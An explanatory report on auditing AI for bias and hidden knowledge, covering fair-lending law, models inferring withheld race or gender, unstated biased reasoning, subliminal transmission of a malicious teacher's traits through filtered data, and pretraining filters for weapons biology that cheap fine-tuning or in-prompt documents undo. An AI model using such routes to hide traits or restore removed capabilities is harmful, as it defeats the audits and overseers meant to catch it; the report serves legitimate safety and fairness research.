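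The law is less clear when a lender learns about the proxy from an audit and keeps using it. In a 1979 constitutional case, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the Supreme Court said that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect is not enough. If courts apply the same standard to credit, the audit won't prove intent by itself, but it could help a claimant. Lenders therefore have a reason not to run audits that could create evidence against them. The self-test privilege removes that reason only for tests that qualify.

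Supporters of the rule replied that lenders remain liable for neutral policies adopted for a discriminatory reason or applied inconsistently. The CFPB made the same point about proxies and added that liability for effects could burden AI developers and so hold back models that would extend credit to more people. It said that if some harmful practices now escape the Act, that was Congress's choice. Documents and unexplained disparities can still support a finding of intent, so discrimination has not become impossible to prove, as some opponents feared. But the remaining claims depend mostly on what people at the lender wrote and knew, which an outside auditor with access only to the model and its decisions cannot see.

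### Where unequal effects still matter

The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so the Supreme Court's 2015 decision under that Act still stands. Mortgage lenders must record race, and because the Act covers home loans, they can also face claims over unequal effects. Credit card companies have no general duty to record race and, under the new Regulation B, no liability for unequal effects. Small-business lenders will start recording owners' race and sex in 2028, but the federal credit rules recognise no claim against them based on effects alone.

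Federal agencies have become much less willing to bring disparate-impact claims under any law. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing them in August 2026, in line with other agencies. Courts will therefore consider the effects of home lending mainly when private claimants or states sue.

Some states intend to keep enforcing disparate-impact protections. On September 17, 2026, 14 state attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, declared in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that these protections remained enforceable under federal and state law, and that neither the president nor federal agencies could rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it warns lenders in those states that a federal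 retreat does not protect them from state enforcement. An anonymous commenter on the CFPB's proposal had predicted that, for this reason, banks would keep their fair-lending programmes largely unchanged.

The attorneys general also recommend collecting data so that organisations can check that their policies are fair. For most lenders this advice conflicts with Regulation B, but the CFPB's rules on requests for information let lenders collect what a state regulation, or an order from or agreement with a state enforcement agency, requires for monitoring compliance. A state that wants auditors to have records of applicants' race could therefore require lenders to ask applicants for this information. Encouraging lenders to collect it would be enough only if they did so through a self-test.

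Opponents and supporters of the effects test have both gone to court. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported in September that the industry group had asked a federal court to strike down the state's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. The CFPB makes the same argument. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, they are challenging the 2026 rule's removal of the effects test and its provisions on discouraging people from applying for credit and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as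 the second suit against the rule.

### The European Union's permission to use sensitive data

In the EU, privacy law is the obstacle to collecting this information. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 made an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is a company that develops a system or has one developed, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. Systems that score people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk.

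The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has widened this exception through a new Article 4a. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Deployers of high-risk systems may now use the data too, as may providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation's stated reason is that bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, and from systems outside the high-risk list, such as some tools for assessing applications for public permits. A bank that buys its scoring model from another company can therefore use the data to test the model on its own customers, which Article 10(5) did not allow for.

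*Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets strict conditions. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must use technical means to limit re-use of the sensitive data, protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and control and document who has access. No other party may receive or see the data. The organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and must keep a written explanation of why it needed them.

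Some of these safeguards could hinder auditors. The ban on access by other parties may shut out independent auditors, depending on whether a firm working under contract counts as another party. Once the data are deleted, a later auditor may have to collect them again to check whether the correction worked. Article 4a permits organisations to use the data but doesn't oblige anyone to supply them, so a bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity still has to ask them or estimate it.

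Sex and age are not among the special categories, so a European auditor who wants to compare men's and women's credit limits, as in the Apple Card investigation, must follow ordinary data protection rules but does not need Article 4a.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have a duty to look for bias. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this duty will start on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, for many stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services. Providers can use Article 4a to prepare until then. The article gives the organisations added in 2026 the same permission but does not oblige them to test.

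| | US self-test exception | EU Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes covered | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | Racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and other special categories, but not sex |
| Must other data be inadequate? | No, but the test must produce information not already in the loan files | Yes |
| Outside firm may run the test | Yes | Unclear |
| Keeping the data | At least 25 months after the test | Delete once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends |
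| Duty to test | None | Providers of high-risk systems only |

US and European rules on keeping data differ. A US lender must keep its self-test records for at least 25 months, and longer if it learns of an investigation or lawsuit, although the privilege may stop investigators from seeing the results. A European bank must delete the sensitive data as soon as it has fixed the problem. If customers later complain that the fix failed, the bank will still have a record of why it needed their ethnicity, but it will no longer have the data to check whether they are right.

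## Can a model work out what it was never told?

A lender can list the columns in its data and test whether each one is a proxy for a withheld attribute. X-rays and résumés have no columns, so a developer who deletes the patient's race or the applicant's name has no list of what else might reveal the same information. Models are good at detecting these other clues. They can also infer facts that a developer left out of the training data, if enough of the remaining material depends on those facts.

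When a developer removes a name from a résumé, an auditor can read what is left and look for clues. Clues are harder to find when the developer removes a fact from the training data, because they may be spread over thousands of documents, none of which reveals the fact by itself.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained image models to predict race, using scans labelled with the race that patients had reported. On chest X-rays, the models' AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 (guessing would give 0.5), and they also did well on images from other hospitals. On mammograms, the AUC was 0.81.

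The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, hardly changed the models' performance. The models usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They even succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

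Gichoya and colleagues concluded that it might be impossible to make a medical model "colorblind" by removing the features that reveal race. They recommended that auditors compare models' performance by race, and that medical datasets include patients' self-reported race where possible. A developer following fairness through unawareness might have deleted those records of race.

Results differ for other kinds of medical data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. But in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart did much worse on race, and their race predictions did not carry over well to other institutions. The models seemed to be detecting other characteristics that differed between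 the racial groups.

The X-ray models learned to recognise race because the researchers trained them on race labels. A model trained to diagnose pneumonia gets no such labels, so the experiments show that X-rays contain information about race, but they don't show that diagnostic models use it. Gichoya and colleagues suggest in their discussion that models do appear to use it, but they base this on earlier studies that found differences in accuracy between racial groups.

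### Networks trained for equal outcomes

Some developers try to equalise outcomes by adding a penalty to a network's training. A common penalty is

λ × (average score for group 1 − average score for group 0)²

where λ sets how much weight fairness gets against accuracy. The developer needs to know people's groups during training, but the finished network receives only the ordinary input, such as a photograph. It would be natural to expect a higher λ to make the network pay less attention to group membership.

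Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found the opposite. They used celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "attractive", "young" and "male", and formed 72 pairs, each with one label to predict and another to treat as the sensitive attribute. For each pair, they trained networks with twelve values of λ, then trained a probe to read the sensitive attribute from each network's last layer. In 71 of 72 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as λ rose. When the task was to predict "attractive" and the sensitive attribute was gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

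The penalty applies only to the scores, so a network that gives men the label "attractive" less often than women can close the gap by recognising men and lowering the threshold for them.

To check whether the networks really did this, Lohaus and colleagues built an imitation whose inner workings they knew. It calculates

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

where f is an ordinary score for attractiveness, g is an estimate of gender, and a₁ and a₂ are numbers chosen to match the fair network's decisions. The imitation agreed with the fair network about as well as a second fair network did when trained from a different random start. The researchers then replaced each person's g with a typical value for the other gender. For the fairest networks, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% from simply retraining.

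This is a flip test on the network's own estimate of gender, so it works even though gender is not an input. Its result is clear only when the effect is large. For networks that predicted smiling, the penalty had reduced the gap between men and women only from about 15 points to 10, and the test changed too few decisions to distinguish the effect of gender from the randomness of training.

An auditor who compared only average outcomes would have approved the fairest networks, even though they appear to judge men and women by different standards. Lohaus and colleagues argue that US law would probably treat these different standards as disparate treatment in areas such as employment and housing. They don't expect the same result from methods that train a network to erase the attribute from its last layer, but they did not test those methods.

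### Hiring decisions and implied race

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied language models that screen job applicants. They gave the models real résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate. In this simple setting, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

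The gaps grew when the researchers made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap for Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, rose from 2 percentage points to 11. Across all the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

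The results also depended on the form of the answer. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first. They came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An auditor who tested only one of these prompts could easily have been wrong about the others.

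Karvonen and Marks then added a single line to anonymised résumés, saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white, in the same two cities, and of broadly similar academic standing. The models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges. The racial gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another that used names for a highly selective job.

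A college can indicate other things besides race, so the researchers looked for evidence inside the models they could download. They recorded the models' activations on a separate set of invented scenarios about people of different races. The difference between the average activations for two groups gives a direction, *u*, along which the model represents race. During the hiring test they replaced each activation *v* with

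*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant therefore gets the same neutral value for race, while the rest of the activation does not change. The researchers did the same for gender.

This typically reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5, including in the college test. The direction came from scenarios that had nothing to do with colleges, so the reduction is good evidence that the models were treating the college as a sign of race. It isn't conclusive, since the direction may carry other information too. The change also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

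Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning when they searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They also looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the implied race or gender changed, and again found no mention of either.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such hidden influences. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. Another writes two versions of each application, with and without a suggested feature, and the model under test decides on both. A feature counts as a hidden influence if significantly more decisions flip in one direction than the other and the tested model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

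In one test, researchers added a sentence about religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. For one applicant, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application and as outweighed by other strengths in the other.

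Written reasoning can still be useful to an auditor. In 83% of the model-feature pairs where the method reported no hidden influence, the model had openly cited the feature. The method requires only query access to the model, but it can test only features that a person or another model has proposed.

### Anonymised résumés in 2026

Employers often delete names and other personal details before anyone screens a résumé. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how well this works with language models. They wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. The models they tested could almost always identify the intended ethnicity and gender, inferring ethnicity from languages and gender from activities and hobbies.

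Eighteen models then judged the applicants. They generally ranked résumé versions with Chinese and Caucasian markers above those with Indian and Malay markers. When a model compared each version with the original résumé, the best-treated group's win rate was on average 6.5 percentage points higher than the worst-treated group's. Asking for an explanation before the judgment raised the average gap to 7.2 points, though the effect varied between models and was not statistically reliable.

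Some of the added details, such as membership of a robotics club, could be relevant to a job, but that probably doesn't explain all of the gap. In a smaller test on four models, the versions differed only in the applicant's languages. None of the jobs required a particular language, but the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in every model.

An employer could respond by deleting the languages too. Chen and Xiao (*Beyond the Name*, 2026) tested this with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney that listed English as the only language. The résumés differed only in a few sentences about community work and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were faint, their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

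The models seemed to make little use of what they could identify. On a 100-point scale, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points. But most of the models shortlisted every applicant, so their shortlists couldn't reveal a difference between the versions. Chen and Xiao accept that their measures were too coarse to detect faint effects.

They also showed that an audit can create a gap. When they made the models choose between two résumés, with no ties allowed, one comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal. Without that option, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first.

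Tan and colleagues allowed ties and ran each comparison in both orders, so this problem does not explain the gaps they found. The two studies used different countries, models and clues, and Tan and colleagues deliberately chose strong stereotypes. Both studies used invented résumés, so neither measures discrimination in real hiring.

A language model can also add new clues to a text. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 30 anonymous job profiles, each paired with 40 male and female names, and asked for résumés in German. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier that counted words could still identify the résumés written for women, with an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o mini and 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

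The strongest clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. No one reading a single résumé would find the word odd. Half the names were Turkish, but the classifier could hardly distinguish those résumés from the ones with German names.

Results from one model may not apply to its successor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening changed direction between generations of models.

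### Information that is present but unused

These studies measured two different things: whether someone could recover the withheld attribute, and whether it affected decisions.

| What was withheld | How well it could be recovered | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Race, from chest X-rays (Gichoya and colleagues) | AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 | Not tested |
| Gender, from photographs (Lohaus and colleagues) | Up to 98% correct | Up to 30% of decisions changed |
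| Ethnicity and gender, from Singapore résumés (Tan and colleagues) | Almost always | Average gap of 6 to 7 points between groups |
| Background, from Sydney résumés (Chen and Xiao) | 76% correct | Less than 0.13 points out of 100 |
| Gender, from German résumés (Leininger and colleagues) | AUC of up to 0.92 | Not tested |

A small example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows how information can be present in a model without affecting its output. A network takes three numbers and calculates three intermediate values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number. Its output is the second of these values. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe could read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the network, but changing that 5 to anything else would leave the output at 9.

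*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* describes three models that estimate breast density from mammograms. After the researchers adapted them to predict race, the models reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, whether or not their original training data had included variation in race. A model trained without that variation could not have learned to use race as a shortcut for density, so the information probably came from general features of the images.

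An auditor can allow for this by running the same probe on an unrelated model. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to diagnose a single disease from X-rays encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Learning to diagnose the disease had therefore added little or no reliance on race. By contrast, *Drop the shortcuts* found that other models can exploit demographic features in X-rays and brain scans as shortcuts, and that disguising those features improved disease detection.

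A more direct test is to remove the information from the model and see whether its behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with a language model and found that a probe's high accuracy did not mean the model used the information. Removing anything from a model may disturb it, so the auditor also needs a control. One control, described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions instead. If that changes the outputs just as much, the auditor can't tell from the first result whether the model used the information.

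A failed probe also proves little, because the probe may be too simple, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. For example, the classifier that could not detect Turkish names in the German résumés only counted single words.

Comparing outcomes can show that groups fare differently, but not that the model used the attribute. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) makes this point about models that analyze tissue samples. It suggests using predictions of sex, age and race to find settings where a model could be using these attributes, then testing directly whether it does. An auditor can run such a test on résumés by changing one clue at a time. If the decisions stay the same over enough résumés, the model isn't using that clue to any important extent, even if a probe can read it. An auditor can't remove race from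 an X-ray as cleanly, so an auditor of a medical model is more likely to need access to its internals.

### Facts left out of the training data

A developer may delete every document that states a fact but keep many others whose contents depend on it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could infer a fact from such indirect evidence. They gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of their distance and direction from places at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement was enough to identify a city.

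When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for (City 50337 was Paris, for example), the models gave the right name 56% of the time. They could also answer questions about a city's country and typical food, which the new training data never mentioned. They did this without writing out any reasoning, so an auditor would have had no record of the inference.

Another task required the models to combine many examples. The researchers trained each model on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing the two with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave for each answer, and correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

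The ability was unreliable. Models could write out simple functions such as *x* + 14 after seeing only inputs and outputs, but struggled with more complicated ones. They did poorly, though better than chance, when the training data mixed two functions and gave neither a name. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

GPT-3.5 also did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt instead of training it on them. It essentially failed on the cities and the coins. An auditor therefore can't rule out a hidden fact by showing a model a sample of the training data and asking what the sample implies.

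The task in the experiment was easier than recovering a truly censored fact, because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and roughly where it was, and had to learn only which code name referred to it. A developer who filters out a dangerous subject also removes much of the background knowledge. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement may be out of date.

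### Traits that pass through filtered data

Training data can also pass on a trait that nothing in the text refers to. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in their 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it produce thousands of lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no special love of owls had no such effect.

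A harmful trait could spread the same way. The researchers used a teacher that earlier training had made malicious, and they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

The effect generally vanished when the teacher and the student had different base models. This suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and the student start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The student can then pick up other things the teacher learned.

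The researchers asked language models to look for signs of the trait in the numbers, but the models could not detect it reliably. Even a strict filter that screens data by meaning would find nothing to remove. Auditors would learn more from a record of which model produced the data, and whether that model shares a base with the one they are testing, than from inspecting the data itself.

If it does, auditors need to test the new model for the teacher's traits. That is easy when they know what to look for, as the researchers did, but few would think to ask a model about its favourite animal.

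## What does a capability test show when dangerous topics were filtered from the training data?

A language model trained on filtered data may fail a virology test because it lacks the knowledge. It may also have the knowledge but not show it, because it refuses to answer or the questions don't bring it out. Even if the knowledge is missing, it may be easy to supply with documents, a search engine or a small amount of fine-tuning.

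Ordinary questions produce a low score in all three cases, so an auditor needs other tests to separate them.

| Test | Absent and hard to supply | Present but suppressed | Absent but easy to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Low score | Low score | Low score |
| Same questions, asked of a version that doesn't refuse | Low | High, if refusals were the cause | Low |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Low | Often recovers | Low |
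| Fine-tuning on the missing subject | Recovers slowly, if at all | Recovers quickly | Recovers at low cost |
| Documents or search results in the prompt | Low | Depends on how the knowledge is suppressed | High |

Training a finished model to refuse questions about a dangerous topic usually leaves its knowledge of the topic in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites earlier work that describes such training as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Filtering is meant to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge. If it works, a low score on a capability test is stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than the same score from a model trained to refuse.

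### Models trained without sensitive biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by commercial standards. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text, then 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science. One model got all the data and the others got filtered versions. The other settings were the same, so the researchers could attribute differences in scores to the filter.

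The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from papers on sensitive biology. Any document containing at least two of the terms went to the second stage, a small classifier that estimated whether the document contained the unwanted knowledge. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

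A "strong" version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list flagged, about 8% of the web documents and 9% of the final mixture. A "weak" version treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the final mixture, and removed 5% of it. The word list was deliberately broad. It caught 98% of the labelled documents that contained the unwanted knowledge, but more than half of the documents it flagged in a varied sample were harmless. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

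To measure what the models knew about the filtered subject, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing would score about 25%, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the options.

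O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. The first leaves out the 405 items that all three of those models had answered correctly without seeing the question. The second doesn't show the model the answer options. Instead, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the most probable as its choice.

| Version of the test | Unfiltered model | Weak filter | Share of the lead over guessing that the filter removed |
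|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 42% |
| The 405 easily guessed questions | 73.3% | 56.8% | 34% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 51% |
| 1,076 questions without options | 36.3% | About 25% | Nearly all |

An auditor using the full test would conclude that more than half of the model's knowledge had survived the filter, while one using the version without options would find almost none. Some of the apparent knowledge is skill at multiple-choice tests. But the version without options may be too strict, because a model that half remembers a fact might recognise the answer in a list but get no credit without one. The unfiltered model also scored only 36% on the version without options, so there was not much knowledge to remove.

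A filter might also remove so many exam-like documents that the model no longer handles multiple-choice questions well. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened to remove sensitive biology. Both models' scores on the 868 questions rose by about two points, so the gap between them barely changed. The filtered model's low score was therefore probably due to missing knowledge of the subject.

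In another experiment, the researchers added documents full of false biology to the training data, expecting scores to fall further. The filtered models' scores often rose instead. False documents shouldn't teach a model correct facts, so the researchers suspect the models got better at recognizing plausible biology answers.

### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the filtered subject. For comparison, they did the same to unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, so they must have had the knowledge all along, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. This is the study's best evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered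 models rather than suppressed.

The next test fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of scientific papers. Circuit-broken models soon returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models also improved but finished below it. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, explains in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that "tamper-resistant" means a model stays below the unfiltered model's score, not that it learns nothing. The group does not expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data.

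The attack was also cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time, and conclude that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the filtered models were still behind when O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them. But someone who can afford 10,000 steps can probably afford to train for twice as long.

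O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation needed is small, but argue that good training data would be harder to get. They used an existing collection of 24,453 papers, part of a set of data and tests that had cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would have to assemble a similar collection on a more dangerous subject, and nobody knows how good it would have to be.

Other experiments differ on how much harder filtering makes the attacker's job. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. When they had removed individual medical words, restoring the largest model's grasp of medical articles took 13 times as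 much fine-tuning text as after unlearning. When they had removed whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning.

O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as resistant to retraining as the methods they compared it with. Their result isn't directly comparable with Rathi and Radford's, because Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text and O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers. Still, an auditor can't assume that every filtered model will be hard to retrain.

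Maiwald and colleagues found much less resistance in models that work with proteins rather than text. They trained models of several sizes without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on those proteins. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, restoring the lost performance cost between $47 and $79.

A developer can also combine filtering with active suppression. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) interrupted ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical articles. With this method, an auditor may no longer be able to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or has had it suppressed, but the amount of retraining needed to gain the capability still indicates how far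 to trust a low score.

### Putting the answer in the prompt

A user may be able to get help with a filtered subject by putting the relevant information in the prompt, without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a sensitive biology paper. The filtered models did little better than chance when given only the questions, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract.

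Circuit breaking worked better here. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed to answer even when given the abstract. But none of the defences worked when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

An auditor who tests a filtered model without documents or search will therefore underestimate what a user could do with it, though how seriously is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the dangerous information, people can find it themselves, so the model may not help them much. Their experiment can't settle this, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract. The experiment shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a text, but not whether it could explain a difficult paper, combine several, or help when something goes wrong in a laboratory. To find out, an auditor would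 need to supply documents and ask harder questions.

### Anthropic's "33%"

Anthropic ran a smaller experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on all the data and one on a filtered version with the same number of documents. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so they calculated the reduction as

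(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

and called it "33% relative". Subtracting the 25% makes sense, because a filter can't remove a model's ability to guess. But a reader who sees only the headline figure may not realise that accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, or that two thirds of the model's lead over guessing remained.

The figure is also imprecise because each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are independent standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between 22% and 44%.

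Even the unfiltered model knew little. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, the unfiltered model's accuracy of 33.7% means that it knew about 12% of them, and the filtered model knew about 8%. Because even the unfiltered model did so badly, the test can't show how well the same filter would work on a much more capable model. It might work better, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Their biggest model, trained with medical words removed, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

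The Anthropic researchers did not test whether fine-tuning or documents in the prompt would restore the lost knowledge, and they recommend that others test this. An auditor therefore can't tell from their experiment how hard it would be to restore.

### Filters fitted to the test

A developer can judge whether a filter works by testing the model for the unwanted knowledge. But if the developer keeps adjusting the filter until the score on that test falls, the score is no longer a fair measure of whether the filter removed everything else it was supposed to.

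Suppose a dangerous subject consists of 1,000 facts, and a test covers 100 of them. A filter built around the test removes 90% of the tested facts but only 40% of the others. Even with no cheating or measurement error, the test shows that 10% of the knowledge is left, while the model still has 10 of the tested facts and 540 of the others, or 55% of the subject.

Both experiments have this weakness to some extent. Anthropic's stated goal was to lower scores on harmful-capability tests as far as possible while preserving scores on harmless ones. The filter discards documents that a classifier rates above a harmfulness threshold, and the researchers compared several filters and thresholds by their WMDP results. They had first chosen among classifiers using artificial "harmful" documents that a language model wrote in answer to WMDP questions.

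Choosing the best of several results also makes a filter look slightly better than it is. If ten filters were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.4 points, the lowest of the ten scores would be about 0.6 points too low on average. That would account for about a fifth of a 2.9-point fall.

Classifiers' scores on the artificial documents were a poor guide to how well they filtered real training data. The classifier that scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, made the filter worse when the researchers added it as a second step. The model trained on the filtered data then did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

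O'Brien and colleagues built their word list and classifier from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. They used the same collection for the fine-tuning attack and for the 1,000 questions with abstracts, so none of these tests is independent of the filter. However, the word list discards 8% of the web documents, which must include much that no WMDP question covers. The filter is probably broader than the way it was built suggests, but only a test on other material could confirm that.

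Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to recognise medical text in general, used it to filter the training data, and tested the resulting models on questions from American and Indian medical exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on both. Filtering can therefore lower scores on tests that played no part in building the filter, at least for a subject as broad as medicine.

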